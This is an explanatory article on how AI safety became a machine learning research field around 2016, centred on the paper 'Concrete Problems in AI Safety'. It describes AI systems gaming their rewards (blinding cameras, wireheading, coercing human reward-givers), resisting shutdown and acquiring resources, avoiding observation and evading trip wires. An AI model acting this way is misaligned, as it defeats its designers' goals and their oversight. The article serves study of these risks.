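# Recasting AI safety as machine learning research around 2016

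## What AI safety meant before 2016

AI safety is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Before 2016, most people working on it were outside machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, and wrote mainly about future machines far more intelligent than any human. In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper on accidents in ordinary learning systems. It described five research problems that they thought others could start on immediately. Several other groups made similar moves at about the same time.

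It is disputed whether the field dropped a set of doubtful assumptions in 2016 or kept most of them and changed the vocabulary. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". In the paper itself, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) likewise saw no need to bring in superintelligent machines. Yet they introduced one of their five problems as a generalisation of "wireheading", the older literature's word for a machine that takes control of its own reward signal.

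### The early framing

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine. He called the runaway process that might follow an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) counts this as speculation and dates the first formal work to the 2000s, when a few writers began to model advanced AI as a rational agent that chooses the action with the highest expected value.

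In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly" for an AI that acts benevolently towards humanity, and described the design features that he thought would produce one. At that time the institute hoped to build such an AI, but its emphasis later moved to the dangers of AI.

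*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a Friendly AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and should act where those wishes agree. It gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. Giving him box A would not help him, since he would have asked for box B had he known the facts. Agreement depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%.

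Yudkowsky thought it was harder to build a machine that would hold to any intended goal without wiping out the human species than to choose the goal. He gave two examples of failure. A machine that pursues presses of a "reward button" might fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers representing total reward, and a machine trained to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

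Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that a goal-seeking system would develop certain "drives" whatever its goal was. A system that no longer exists cannot achieve anything, so self-preservation follows from almost any goal. Omohundro argued in the same way that the system would try to improve itself, resist changes to its goal and acquire resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, gave the early framing its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Four of his ideas recur in the later debate:

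- The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom meant by intelligence something like skill at prediction and planning, and he directed the thesis at people who expect a cleverer machine to arrive at kinder goals by itself.
- Instrumental convergence is a broader version of Omohundro's point. Agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because resources and freedom from interference are useful for nearly everything.
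- Perverse instantiation happens when a system achieves its goal as written, in a way that whoever wrote it would reject. Burden and colleagues offer the case of a machine that ends world hunger by killing the hungry.
- The paperclip maximiser is a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which ends by turning the Earth into paperclips and stops anyone from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. A limit of one million does not obviously help: the machine can never be quite certain of its count, and so has a use for the whole planet as equipment for recounting.

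*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, attributes the danger to the intense pursuit of a precise but flawed goal. A machine could pursue such a goal even if it understood its instructions correctly.

Burden and colleagues reduce the case to a short argument. Sudden progress produces a superintelligent agent that can dominate the rest of the world. Because of instrumental convergence, nearly any goal would lead such an agent to catastrophe, unless its designers take great care. Much of this is open to doubt, including the suddenness, the single general agent and the assumption that it maximises anything. Burden and colleagues observe that humans, the most general intelligences known, do not obviously maximise anything. Many machine learning systems do, in a sense, which is probably why people could apply the argument to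 machine learning.

### Four ideas from machine learning

An objective function is the quantity that a designer builds a system to maximise or minimise. For a spam filter, it might be the number of messages sorted wrongly, and training adjusts the filter's internal numbers to reduce that count. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a textbook example of how an objective can go wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container has the objective of picking up as much dirt as possible. If a room holds 50 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans it once scores 50, while a robot that keeps dumping the dirt and picking it up again scores 500 after ten collections. The designer can fix this by measuring how clean the floor is instead.

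Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. For a program that plays a video game, the reward can be the score. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of a sum such as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now. Discounting is relevant to the early framing of AI safety because an agent that discounts the future steeply has less reason to spend time gathering resources first. Russell and colleagues list the effect of discounting on resource acquisition as a research topic.

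A system learns from examples called training data, and its designers measure it on separate examples called test data. Good test results are informative only to the extent that the test data resemble what the system will meet in use. *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (Steinhardt, 2015) cites a program that recognised names in text with 92% accuracy on one collection of documents and 58% on another that looked much the same.

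In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. Suppose a commuter drives 25 minutes by a free road every day when a toll tunnel would take 15. A program might infer that she would rather save the toll than ten minutes. It might also infer that she dislikes tunnels, and her driving alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The method is attractive for safety because nobody has to write the objective by hand.

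### The letter, the priorities paper and the grants

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, did more than most to bring the two literatures together. In a 2014 debate on Edge.org, which GiveWell quotes at length, he restated the early framing as a fact about optimisation. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, they may find the solution highly undesirable. For example, a traffic signal might divide a 90-second cycle between cars and pedestrians, with an objective that counts only the cars that get through. Every second given to pedestrians reduces that count, so the best setting gives cars all 90 seconds and pedestrians never cross. The same mathematics applies to a superintelligence. Russell's alarm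 rested on the further premise that a highly capable decision maker with internet access could affect humanity irreversibly.

Early in 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation led by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference on the future of AI and published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people signed it, including the leading neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun and the founders of the AI company DeepMind, as well as Bostrom, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

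It is hard to know what the signatures meant, because the letter was worded broadly enough that someone who cared only about self-driving cars could have signed it. GiveWell admitted this uncertainty but argued that there were grounds for concern either way. Either the signatories took loss of control seriously, or they had signed without thinking about it, which meant that people well placed to examine the risk were failing to do so. Since GiveWell reached the same conclusion in both cases, the letter itself gave its argument little support.

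Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the research agenda that accompanied the letter, with comments from established AI researchers, such as Eric Horvitz and Tom Dietterich, and from Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI. The later journal version has short-term and long-term parts, and both group the computer science under the same four headings. Verification concerns whether the engineers built the system right, validity whether they built the right system, security whether outsiders can deliberately manipulate it, and control whether people can still correct it once it is running.

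The difference between verification and validity matters most for later work. Russell and colleagues write a verification theorem as "if the environment satisfies φ, then behaviour satisfies ψ". An engineer can prove the theorem and still have a harmful machine, because φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. In the vacuum cleaner example, ψ is the wrong requirement. No proof can rule out that failure in general, since nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

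In their long-term sections, Russell and colleagues repeat almost all of the early framing and cite Omohundro and Bostrom. They warn that very capable learning agents may manipulate their own reward signals, and they compare this to Goodhart's law, the economists' rule that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. They discuss acquiring resources and resisting shutdown as natural subgoals, and suggest experiments on "simple systems that display these subgoals". This is a new kind of suggestion, because it means looking in a small program for behavior predicted by a philosophical argument about superintelligence. Without claiming that superintelligence is likely, they argue that a non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as home insurance makes sense even when a fire is unlikely.

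Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to run a grants programme, and about 300 teams applied for a total of roughly $100 million. Researchers need funding, so the applications are better evidence that many could describe their work in the programme's terms than that they shared Bostrom's fears.

### Steinhardt and Christiano

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, two of whom had already written informally about the subject, and it credits their posts with inspiring parts of the paper.

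In June 2015, Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote an essay for other researchers arguing that AI deserves as much safety engineering as a bridge. He thought this was true even of the systems of the day, because their statistical models were opaque, hard to divide into separate parts and prone to fail when the data changed. He expected few colleagues to disagree. He also argued, more tentatively, that AI deserves precautions beyond ordinary engineering, using harm to a large fraction of the world's population as his standard. He named several possible causes of such harm, including cyberattacks, mass unemployment and "mis-optimization", in which a highly capable AI acquires a lot of power while pursuing too narrow a goal.

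That last risk comes from Bostrom, but Steinhardt supported it with an argument from machine learning. A system that has learned a false fact can detect the error when its predictions fail, but learning the wrong values does not make its predictions fail. People also cannot easily provide training data to correct those values, because they are often mistaken about what they value and often act against it. Steinhardt therefore expected capabilities to improve more easily than values. He did not accept the strongest form of the orthogonality thesis, but he thought the difficulty of learning values led to similar conclusions in many cases.

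Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, wrote a series of online essays, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, with support from a Future of Life Institute grant. In *A possible stance for AI control research*, he proposed that researchers look for "scalable" methods, meaning methods that don't work less well as AI improves, and test them on existing systems. A method that depends on users understanding and rating everything an agent has done may work well now but become unreliable later. He argued for starting with current techniques because researchers can experiment with them, and because the people who build AI systems will eventually have to build the safeguards in. He also argued that if powerful AI is a long way off, a larger and better-informed community will redo most of the early work anyway.

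Christiano himself addressed a good objection to this advice. Somebody who had followed it in the 1970s would have worked on controlling expert systems, which are programs made of hand-written rules, and little of that work would be useful today. He replied that such research still sounded worthwhile to him, because even a 10% chance that those techniques would scale far past human level would have been a huge consideration. The 10% is his own guess, and his reply is much weaker for anyone who would have put the chance at 1%.

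Christiano was interested in present-day systems but still used the early framing. In *Scalable AI control*, he proposed to compare how effectively agents serve different values by how well they perform on what Bostrom had called convergent instrumental subgoals. He attributed most catastrophic scenarios to AI systems that fail to pursue those subgoals on humanity's behalf.

### Open Philanthropy's question

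The staff of the Open Philanthropy Project, which GiveWell was then developing to find large causes for donors, already knew the arguments for taking AI risk seriously. According to GiveWell, they first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with these arguments. In October 2013, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he, Dario Amodei and Steinhardt often found themselves calling what MIRI did "a bad strategy", according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

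The staff paused their inquiry when they heard of the 2015 conference, which they attended. They gave part of an answer in their overview that August. They had looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risk, and had approached senior computer scientists, but found most of the objections unconvincing. Many critics were arguing against the idea of conscious machines with hostile feelings, but the serious worry was a badly specified objective. This misunderstanding may explain the poor objections, but it explains less well why so many researchers had not engaged at all.

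A more practical explanation is that machine learning researchers had nothing to work on. GiveWell noted that MIRI's research involved more formal logic and philosophy than most machine learning did, and a researcher who trained neural networks could not easily turn it into an experiment. Some also thought the whole subject was a diversion. Baum (2016) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many people in AI had reacted poorly to the focus on superintelligence.

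GiveWell's overview listed more workable topics, such as learning values from data, recognising when a prediction is unreliable and staying accurate when the context changes. GiveWell thought it plausible that progress on these topics would reduce the risk from advanced AI. The overview's main advisers on the topic, Amodei and Steinhardt, went on to write the 2016 paper with Christiano and three others, so this was hardly an outside opinion.

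### Translating a problem and replacing it

A machine learning researcher can translate an older safety problem, restating it in machine learning terms while keeping its structure and assumptions, or replace it with a different problem that makes sense to someone who rejects those assumptions. Both can use the same vocabulary, so the way to tell them apart is to remove an assumption and see whether there is still a reason to do the research.

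The name-recognition program that fell from 92% to 58% is not an agent and has no plans, and an engineer who thought *Superintelligence* entirely mistaken would still want to fix it. Christiano's use of instrumental subgoals does little more than restate an older concern in machine learning terms, because the measure is of little use unless capable agents really would converge on those subgoals.

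The vacuum cleaner is harder to classify. Like the system in Yudkowsky's reward button example, it maximises the quantity its designer wrote down rather than what the designer wanted, but it needs no great intelligence, and its owner can switch it off. Whether research on such a machine applies to a superintelligence depends on whether the same failure persists, and gets harder to correct, as systems become more capable.

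## The paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with John Schulman of OpenAI and with Steinhardt and Christiano. The paper's running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot, a more capable version of the textbook vacuum cleaner.

Many machine learning researchers had wondered "just how much safety research can be done today", according to OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), an announcement by Christiano and his colleague Greg Brockman. The paper's six authors responded with five problems they considered "ready for experimentation". Some of these were already being added to OpenAI Gym, the company's collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. Holden Karnofsky, recommending the paper on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, wrote that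 this was the sort of research the organization would be most excited to fund. He also disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers of the organization.

### The argument for studying accidents

Amodei and colleagues describe an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. This can happen in almost any branch of engineering and with a system of any intelligence.

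Most public discussion of AI accidents had been about badly specified objectives in superintelligent agents. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that a productive discussion did not need such extreme cases, and that starting from them could lead to speculation without precision. It credited this complaint to earlier critics, among them the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. The paper argued that it was usually better to describe the risk as practical problems with current methods, as long as the problems were general enough to matter for later systems too.

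"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave three reasons to expect the problems to grow. First, reinforcement learning was becoming more promising, and it ties a system closely to its environment, since each action changes what the system encounters next. Second, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, which leaves more things to damage and more ways to cheat. The paper suggested that the simplicity of earlier systems might explain why so few people had studied these problems. Third, systems were gaining autonomy. A speech recogniser that only gives its output to a person has little opportunity to do harm, while a program running an industrial process can do harm that nobody is in a position to correct.

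Olah, announcing the paper for Google, called the five problems "minor issues today", so the case for working on them rests mainly on a forecast that people will keep giving learning systems more to do and checking them less. This is a much more modest forecast than an intelligence explosion.

In August 2016 Amodei, who had by then moved to OpenAI, defended this approach in a conversation with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. He had found two bodies of writing on how AI systems go wrong. The machine learning papers were scattered and often tied to one application, and many predated the recent advances in neural networks. He found Bostrom and Yudkowsky "quite thought provoking", but he thought researchers should for the time being stick to the kinds of system that people were building. He wanted to occupy the "middle space" between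 the two bodies of writing.

Amodei did not rule out the extreme scenarios. He told Baum that Bostrom seemed to be describing the same problems in a system more powerful than humans, and that his disagreement with people who worried about such systems was "more tactical". He valued the empirical feedback loop, in which a researcher suspects that a system has some problem, tests it, perhaps finds only part of the problem, and tries again, because this cannot be done with a machine that does not exist. By his account, the paper was well received even by Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher known for dismissing long-term worries.

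Amodei took the position further a year later. According to Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he thought safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning even for someone who gave long-term safety no weight. Kaufman asked why anyone should then do it for altruistic reasons, when companies also want their systems to do as they are told. Amodei replied that such research has greater benefits in the long run than in the short run, and so tends to get too little investment. An engineer can justify a given project without any view about advanced AI, but the claim that the field neglects such projects depends partly on how large the later benefits are.

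### Where the design went wrong

Amodei and colleagues sort their five problems by where the design went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective function, and maximizing it would do harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Scalable oversight deals with an objective that the designer knows, or can find out by asking someone, but cannot practically evaluate often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few judgements. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right and a system with perfect beliefs would behave well, but the actual system has too little data, badly chosen data or too crude a model.

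The abstract describes this last pair as bad behaviour during the learning process, which is slightly inaccurate. A robot that finishes training in a factory and then misbehaves in an office is no longer learning. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, a note for the Future of Life Institute, described the pair more accurately as extrapolation from limited training data or with an inadequate model.

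The distinction affects how to fix the machine. More experience would help a robot that broke a vase because it had never learned that vases break. But if the robot could already predict the breakage and its objective gave vases no weight, more experience would only help it get past them faster.

### Side effects

If a robot is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could penalize that, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. Russell had made the same point about variables that an objective leaves out. Amodei and colleagues thought designers usually want the robot to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

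"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives two reasons to look for a general solution to side effects. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning, so a method that works for one task may carry over to others. Side effects are also likely to be bad on average, because people usually arrange their surroundings to suit themselves and a random change tends to spoil that arrangement.

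Their main suggestion is an impact regulariser, a penalty for changing the environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, later work from DeepMind, write the total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the new state s is from some baseline state s′, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. Say that walking through the vase saves time worth 1 point and that breaking it incurs a penalty of 5. The robot goes round. A cooking robot that earns 50 points for an omelette will still break three eggs at 5 points each, as it should.

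The baseline is hard to choose. The simplest choice is the starting state, which makes the penalty d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the current state and the state when the robot began. Amodei and colleagues called this "very naive", because the robot would then resist every change, including natural processes and other people's actions. Krakovna and colleagues built a small example in which a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer, and a robot has to reach a square on the other side of the restaurant. The robot can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the penalty gives the robot a reason to keep the sushi from the customer.

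A "do nothing" baseline fixes this. The designer compares the state the robot brings about with the state that would have followed under a passive policy, π_null, in which the robot stands still. The customer eats the sushi in both cases, so the robot is not penalized for it. The penalty covers only changes the robot causes. Amodei and colleagues noted that standing still is not always passive, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box when it stops. They suggested replacing π_null with a policy already known to be safe, even if it does the task badly, and improving from there.

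The "do nothing" baseline also has another flaw, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. This time a vase is on the belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase differs from the baseline, and the robot is penalized at every step the vase stays intact. The robot therefore scores best by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt.

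One way to stop this is to compare the result only with what would have happened if the robot had skipped its latest action. The penalty for each change then applies once, when the robot earns the reward. But putting a vase on a conveyor belt breaks nothing immediately, and by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. To catch such delayed effects, the designer has to simulate ahead both with and without the action. Even with a good baseline, the penalty depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as either a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

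"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising a robot's influence, to keep it out of positions where it could easily do damage. One might prefer a cleaning robot not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. An existing measure that seems suitable is empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and the future state of its environment. This is roughly how many bits of information the agent could transmit through its effect on the world. An agent that can reliably produce any one of eight different outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, while an agent whose actions change nothing has none. Researchers normally reward agents for empowerment, which teaches them to avoid walls and pick up keys, but the idea here was to subtract it from the reward.

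Empowerment works poorly as a penalty because it measures how precisely an agent controls its environment, not how large the consequences are. A robot that can press or not press a button gets at most one bit of empowerment from that choice, even if the button cuts off power to a million houses, so the penalty would hardly discourage it from going near the button. If somebody nearby is writing down everything the robot does, its empowerment is at the maximum, because its actions determine exactly what goes on the page. The penalty would therefore give the robot a reason to avoid being watched. The robot might also smash a vase now to lose the option of smashing it later.

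The remaining suggestions rely less on measuring change. A side effect that everyone likes does no harm, so the aim is to avoid damaging other people's interests. A robot that understood those interests would not need a crude penalty. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions work at Berkeley in which a robot and a human pursue the human's goals together, but it describes practical systems of that kind as a long way off. It also proposes making the robot uncertain about its reward function while assuming that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. The robot would then tend to leave things alone, although the designer would again have to define what counts as a change.

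"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a simple experiment to test whether an agent moving a block through a room full of vases can learn to avoid them without being told to. The vases are in different places in each episode so that the agent can't memorise a route. If a penalty for side effects worked there, researchers would try it in real environments and then on entirely new tasks.

### Reward hacking

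A robot with side effects damages something else while doing its task, whereas a robot that hacks its reward scores well without doing the task as its designer meant it. Amodei and colleagues begin with an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function, a programming error that lets it replace its score with an enormous number. The designer would call this a bug, but the learning algorithm treats it like any other strategy that produces reward. Evolutionary search had already produced such surprises. In one case, researchers tried to evolve a circuit that would keep time, and it turned into a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer.

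"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six sources of reward hacking. The first is that an agent usually observes its goal only in part. For example, a designer may want a clean office, but the robot can only detect mess through its camera, so the designer rewards it for seeing no mess. The robot can then earn the reward by blocking its camera. In theory, some reward function written in terms of the robot's observations and actions is always equivalent to the true objective, but it often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that it can't be used in practice.

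Complexity is another source of reward hacking. Long programs contain more bugs than short ones, and a powerful agent in a rich environment has more strategies that could trigger them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example that a player can, in principle, execute arbitrary computer code from within a Super Mario game.

Some rewards depend on abstract concepts, such as whether a room is tidy, and the designer may have to train a neural network to recognise them. Such networks give badly wrong answers on some specially constructed inputs. If a learned reward function has absurdly high values in even one direction, an agent searching for high reward may well find them.

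Goodhart's law is the fourth source. A designer notices that the robot's success in cleaning an office is normally proportional to the amount of bleach it uses, and rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain, because the correlation held only while nobody was optimising for bleach use.

Feedback loops are a special case in which the measure amplifies itself. If a program shows popular advertisements in larger type, the larger type draws more clicks, and an advertisement with one lucky burst of clicks can remain the most popular permanently. Clicks are then no longer a measure of which advertisements people find useful.

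The last source, environmental embedding, is the closest to the older literature. Textbooks treat the reward as coming directly from the environment, but in practice a physical device has to compute it. An agent that can act broadly enough can tamper with that device. For instance, a program that plays a board game could interfere with the sensor that counts its points. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the old name for this, wireheading, and describes it as particularly hard to prevent. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

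Some of these sources of reward hacking can affect simple systems, while others require more capable ones. A very simple robot could learn to close its eyes, and advertising systems had already suffered from feedback loops. Tampering with a sensor or coercing a supervisor requires an agent that can take a wide range of actions and has some model of where its reward comes from, which no system had in 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that reward hacking in simple systems often did not occur, or did little damage before somebody corrected it. It also noted that reinforcement learning agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games, and that an agent that has found an easy source of reward has no reason to stop.

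"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that even if all these cases are mistakes by individual designers, mistakes with common causes are a proper subject for research. If designers in very different fields keep going wrong because their systems observe only part of the goal, telling each of them to write objectives more carefully will not achieve much.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offered ten remedies for reward hacking, most of them described in a few sentences. Several would make the reward harder to fool. A designer could combine several reward functions, by averaging them or taking the lowest, though some bad behaviour might still score well on all of them. The reward function could itself be an agent that looks for situations the robot rates highly and a human rates poorly, but it would have to be in some sense more powerful than the robot it checks. Capping the reward would remove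 the incentive for strategies with a tiny chance of a huge reward, but it would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing messes, since that requires only an ordinary reward.

Other remedies keep the agent from tampering with its reward. Engineers can isolate the reward signal with the methods of computer security, or train a reward function in advance and freeze it, though it then can't improve either. With model lookahead, they can give the agent negative reward for planning to replace its reward function, since a penalty would have no effect after the replacement. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" compares this to a person who knows they would probably enjoy an addictive drug but doesn't want to become an addict.

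"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that an agent with the right objective would leave alone. If the agent exploits one, an alarm alerts the engineers, who stop the agent. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire, avoid it and do its damage less visibly. This is one of the few places where the paper discusses an agent that outwits its supervisors, and the argument here concerns future systems rather than those of 2016.

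"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments with the "delusion box", an imaginary device from earlier theoretical work that lets an agent alter its own observations. An agent that uses it appears to receive high reward while nothing in the world improves. Researchers can attach such a box to any reinforcement learning environment, but the paper suggested it would be even better to build simulations where the opportunity arises naturally, such as a physics model detailed enough for an agent to bend the light around its own camera. The experiments would test whether a learning method could keep an agent pursuing the external goal when altering its observations was easier.

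### Scalable oversight

The designer of a cleaning robot might want to maximise how happy users would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. No one will do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible. Relying on these signals can make the previous two problems worse. A user would find the broken vase and the mess under the rug during an inspection of several hours, but might miss both in a quick glance.

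The same robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones. It could ask everyone in the office about every object, but no one would buy one that did. In the conversation with Baum, Amodei gave the example of a concert ticket, which is rubbish if the concert was yesterday and valuable if it is tomorrow. He was optimistic about the cleaning robot itself and called it "kind of a parable" about how subtle human preferences can be.

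The main proposal, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, came from one of Christiano's essays. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, but the researchers judge it by its reward in all of them. If a person grades 100 of 1,000 episodes, the simplest method is to learn from those 100 and ignore the rest, which makes learning very slow. The aim is to use the other 900 so well that the agent learns almost as fast as if someone had graded everything. In one version, the graded episodes are a random selection. In the version that Amodei and colleagues found most interesting, the agent requests the grades it would learn most from.

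The agent can use ungraded episodes in several ways. It can train a model to predict the reward from what it observes, and rely on those predictions while allowing for their uncertainty. It can also learn how its environment works, because it sees the consequences of its actions even when it doesn't see the reward. Much of the task is finding easily obtained signals that predict the true reward, and learning when they stop predicting it. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts a detailed evaluation quite well, and later that visible dirt is easier to check and still a useful guide.

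"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" expresses the hope that this would also encourage honesty. A robot that hides a mess under the rug makes the user's reaction a worse predictor of the real reward, and so loses useful information. The argument depends on the rare, expensive evaluation being reliable. If a careful inspector also fails to look under the rug, the robot loses nothing by hiding the mess.

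Another approach is hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and delegates the work to sub-agents, which delegate in turn. Each level sets rewards for the one below, so the top level can learn from very infrequent human feedback while the lower levels receive plenty of guidance. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes in a footnote that sub-agents may fail to serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as an AI system may fail to serve a human's, so the approach partly reproduces the problem it is meant to solve.

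"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed starting with a standard exercise, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and giving the agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes. It predicted that this would succeed. The next experiments would use Atari games, in which an agent might learn from a handful of true scores and otherwise read the score on the screen. Researchers could then let the agent alter the displayed score without changing the real one, and see what it learned to do. The paper presented the method as useful to reinforcement learning apart from any concern about safety, which was the kind of research Amodei wanted.

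### Safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error must sometimes try actions that don't look best, or it might never discover better ones. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A common rule, epsilon-greedy exploration, picks a random action some small fraction of the time, regardless of danger. More sophisticated methods follow one exploratory plan for a long time, and a consistently bad plan could do more harm than scattered random moves.

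Engineers often deal with this by writing in an override. A robot helicopter, for example, may be programmed to spin its propellers and climb whenever it is too close to the ground. That works when the designers can list the dangers, but the list for a program that runs a power grid would be very long. Amodei and colleagues thought an agent could often learn about a danger without meeting it, as a person can learn about tigers from a book.

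"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes safe exploration as probably the most studied of its five problems, and its section on the topic mostly reviews existing methods. One family of methods changes what the agent maximises. A standard agent prefers a policy that earns 100 points on 99 days and loses 1,000 on the hundredth, for an average of 89, to one that earns 85 every day. An agent that maximises its worst result, or is penalised for variable results, prefers the steadier policy. Few people had tried such methods with deep neural networks.

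Other methods limit where the agent explores. It can begin by imitating human demonstrations, or make its mistakes in a simulator, though no simulator captures everything. A quadcopter high above the ground can experiment freely because someone has time to rescue it. Engineers with a controller they trust can allow any dive that it could pull out of. The agent might also ask a person before doing something risky, but it has to recognise the risk and have something safe to do while it waits.

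"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes testing agents in a collection of toy environments with many different traps, which careless agents would fall into and clever ones could foresee. Autonomous helicopter contests and Mars rover simulations already tested for particular disasters, but variety is essential because an agent can learn to avoid one disaster without becoming more careful in general.

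### Distributional shift

A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the first office pet it meets with soap. A system that performs badly in a new setting may also be highly confident in its wrong answers. Amodei and colleagues had seen this in speech recognisers trained on clear recordings, which transcribed noisy ones badly but with great confidence. A medical program that makes a confident mistake may never send the case to a doctor.

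"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls the distribution of the training data p₀ and the distribution of the data encountered in use p∗. There are usually plenty of labelled examples (inputs x paired with correct answers y) in training, but few or none in use. A good system should often do well on p∗ and detect when it is doing badly.

One approach assumes covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input does not (p₀(y|x) = p∗(y|x)). Researchers can then correct for the new mix by importance weighting, which counts each training example in proportion to p∗(x)/p₀(x). Suppose 90% of the robot's training images came from factories and 10% from offices, and it will now work half the time in each. Each factory image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each office image gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the robot misjudges 2% of factory images and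 20% of office images, its unweighted error on the training data is 3.8%. Weighting raises the estimate to 11%, which is the error rate it will have in its new job.

Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, sets out why this works in general. For any quantity g(x), such as the error on an input, the weighted average over the training distribution is

∫ [p∗(x)/p₀(x)] g(x) p₀(x) dx = ∫ g(x) p∗(x) dx

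because p₀ cancels. The right-hand side is the ordinary average over the new distribution.

The estimate is therefore correct on average, but it may be very inaccurate for any particular dataset. The variance of the weights is ∫ p∗(x)²/p₀(x) dx − 1. The fraction is very large where p₀ is tiny and p∗ is not, and the integral can be infinite. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) showed in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that, for two normal distributions, the variance is finite only if the standard deviation of the training data is more than √2/2, or about 71%, of that of the data encountered in use.

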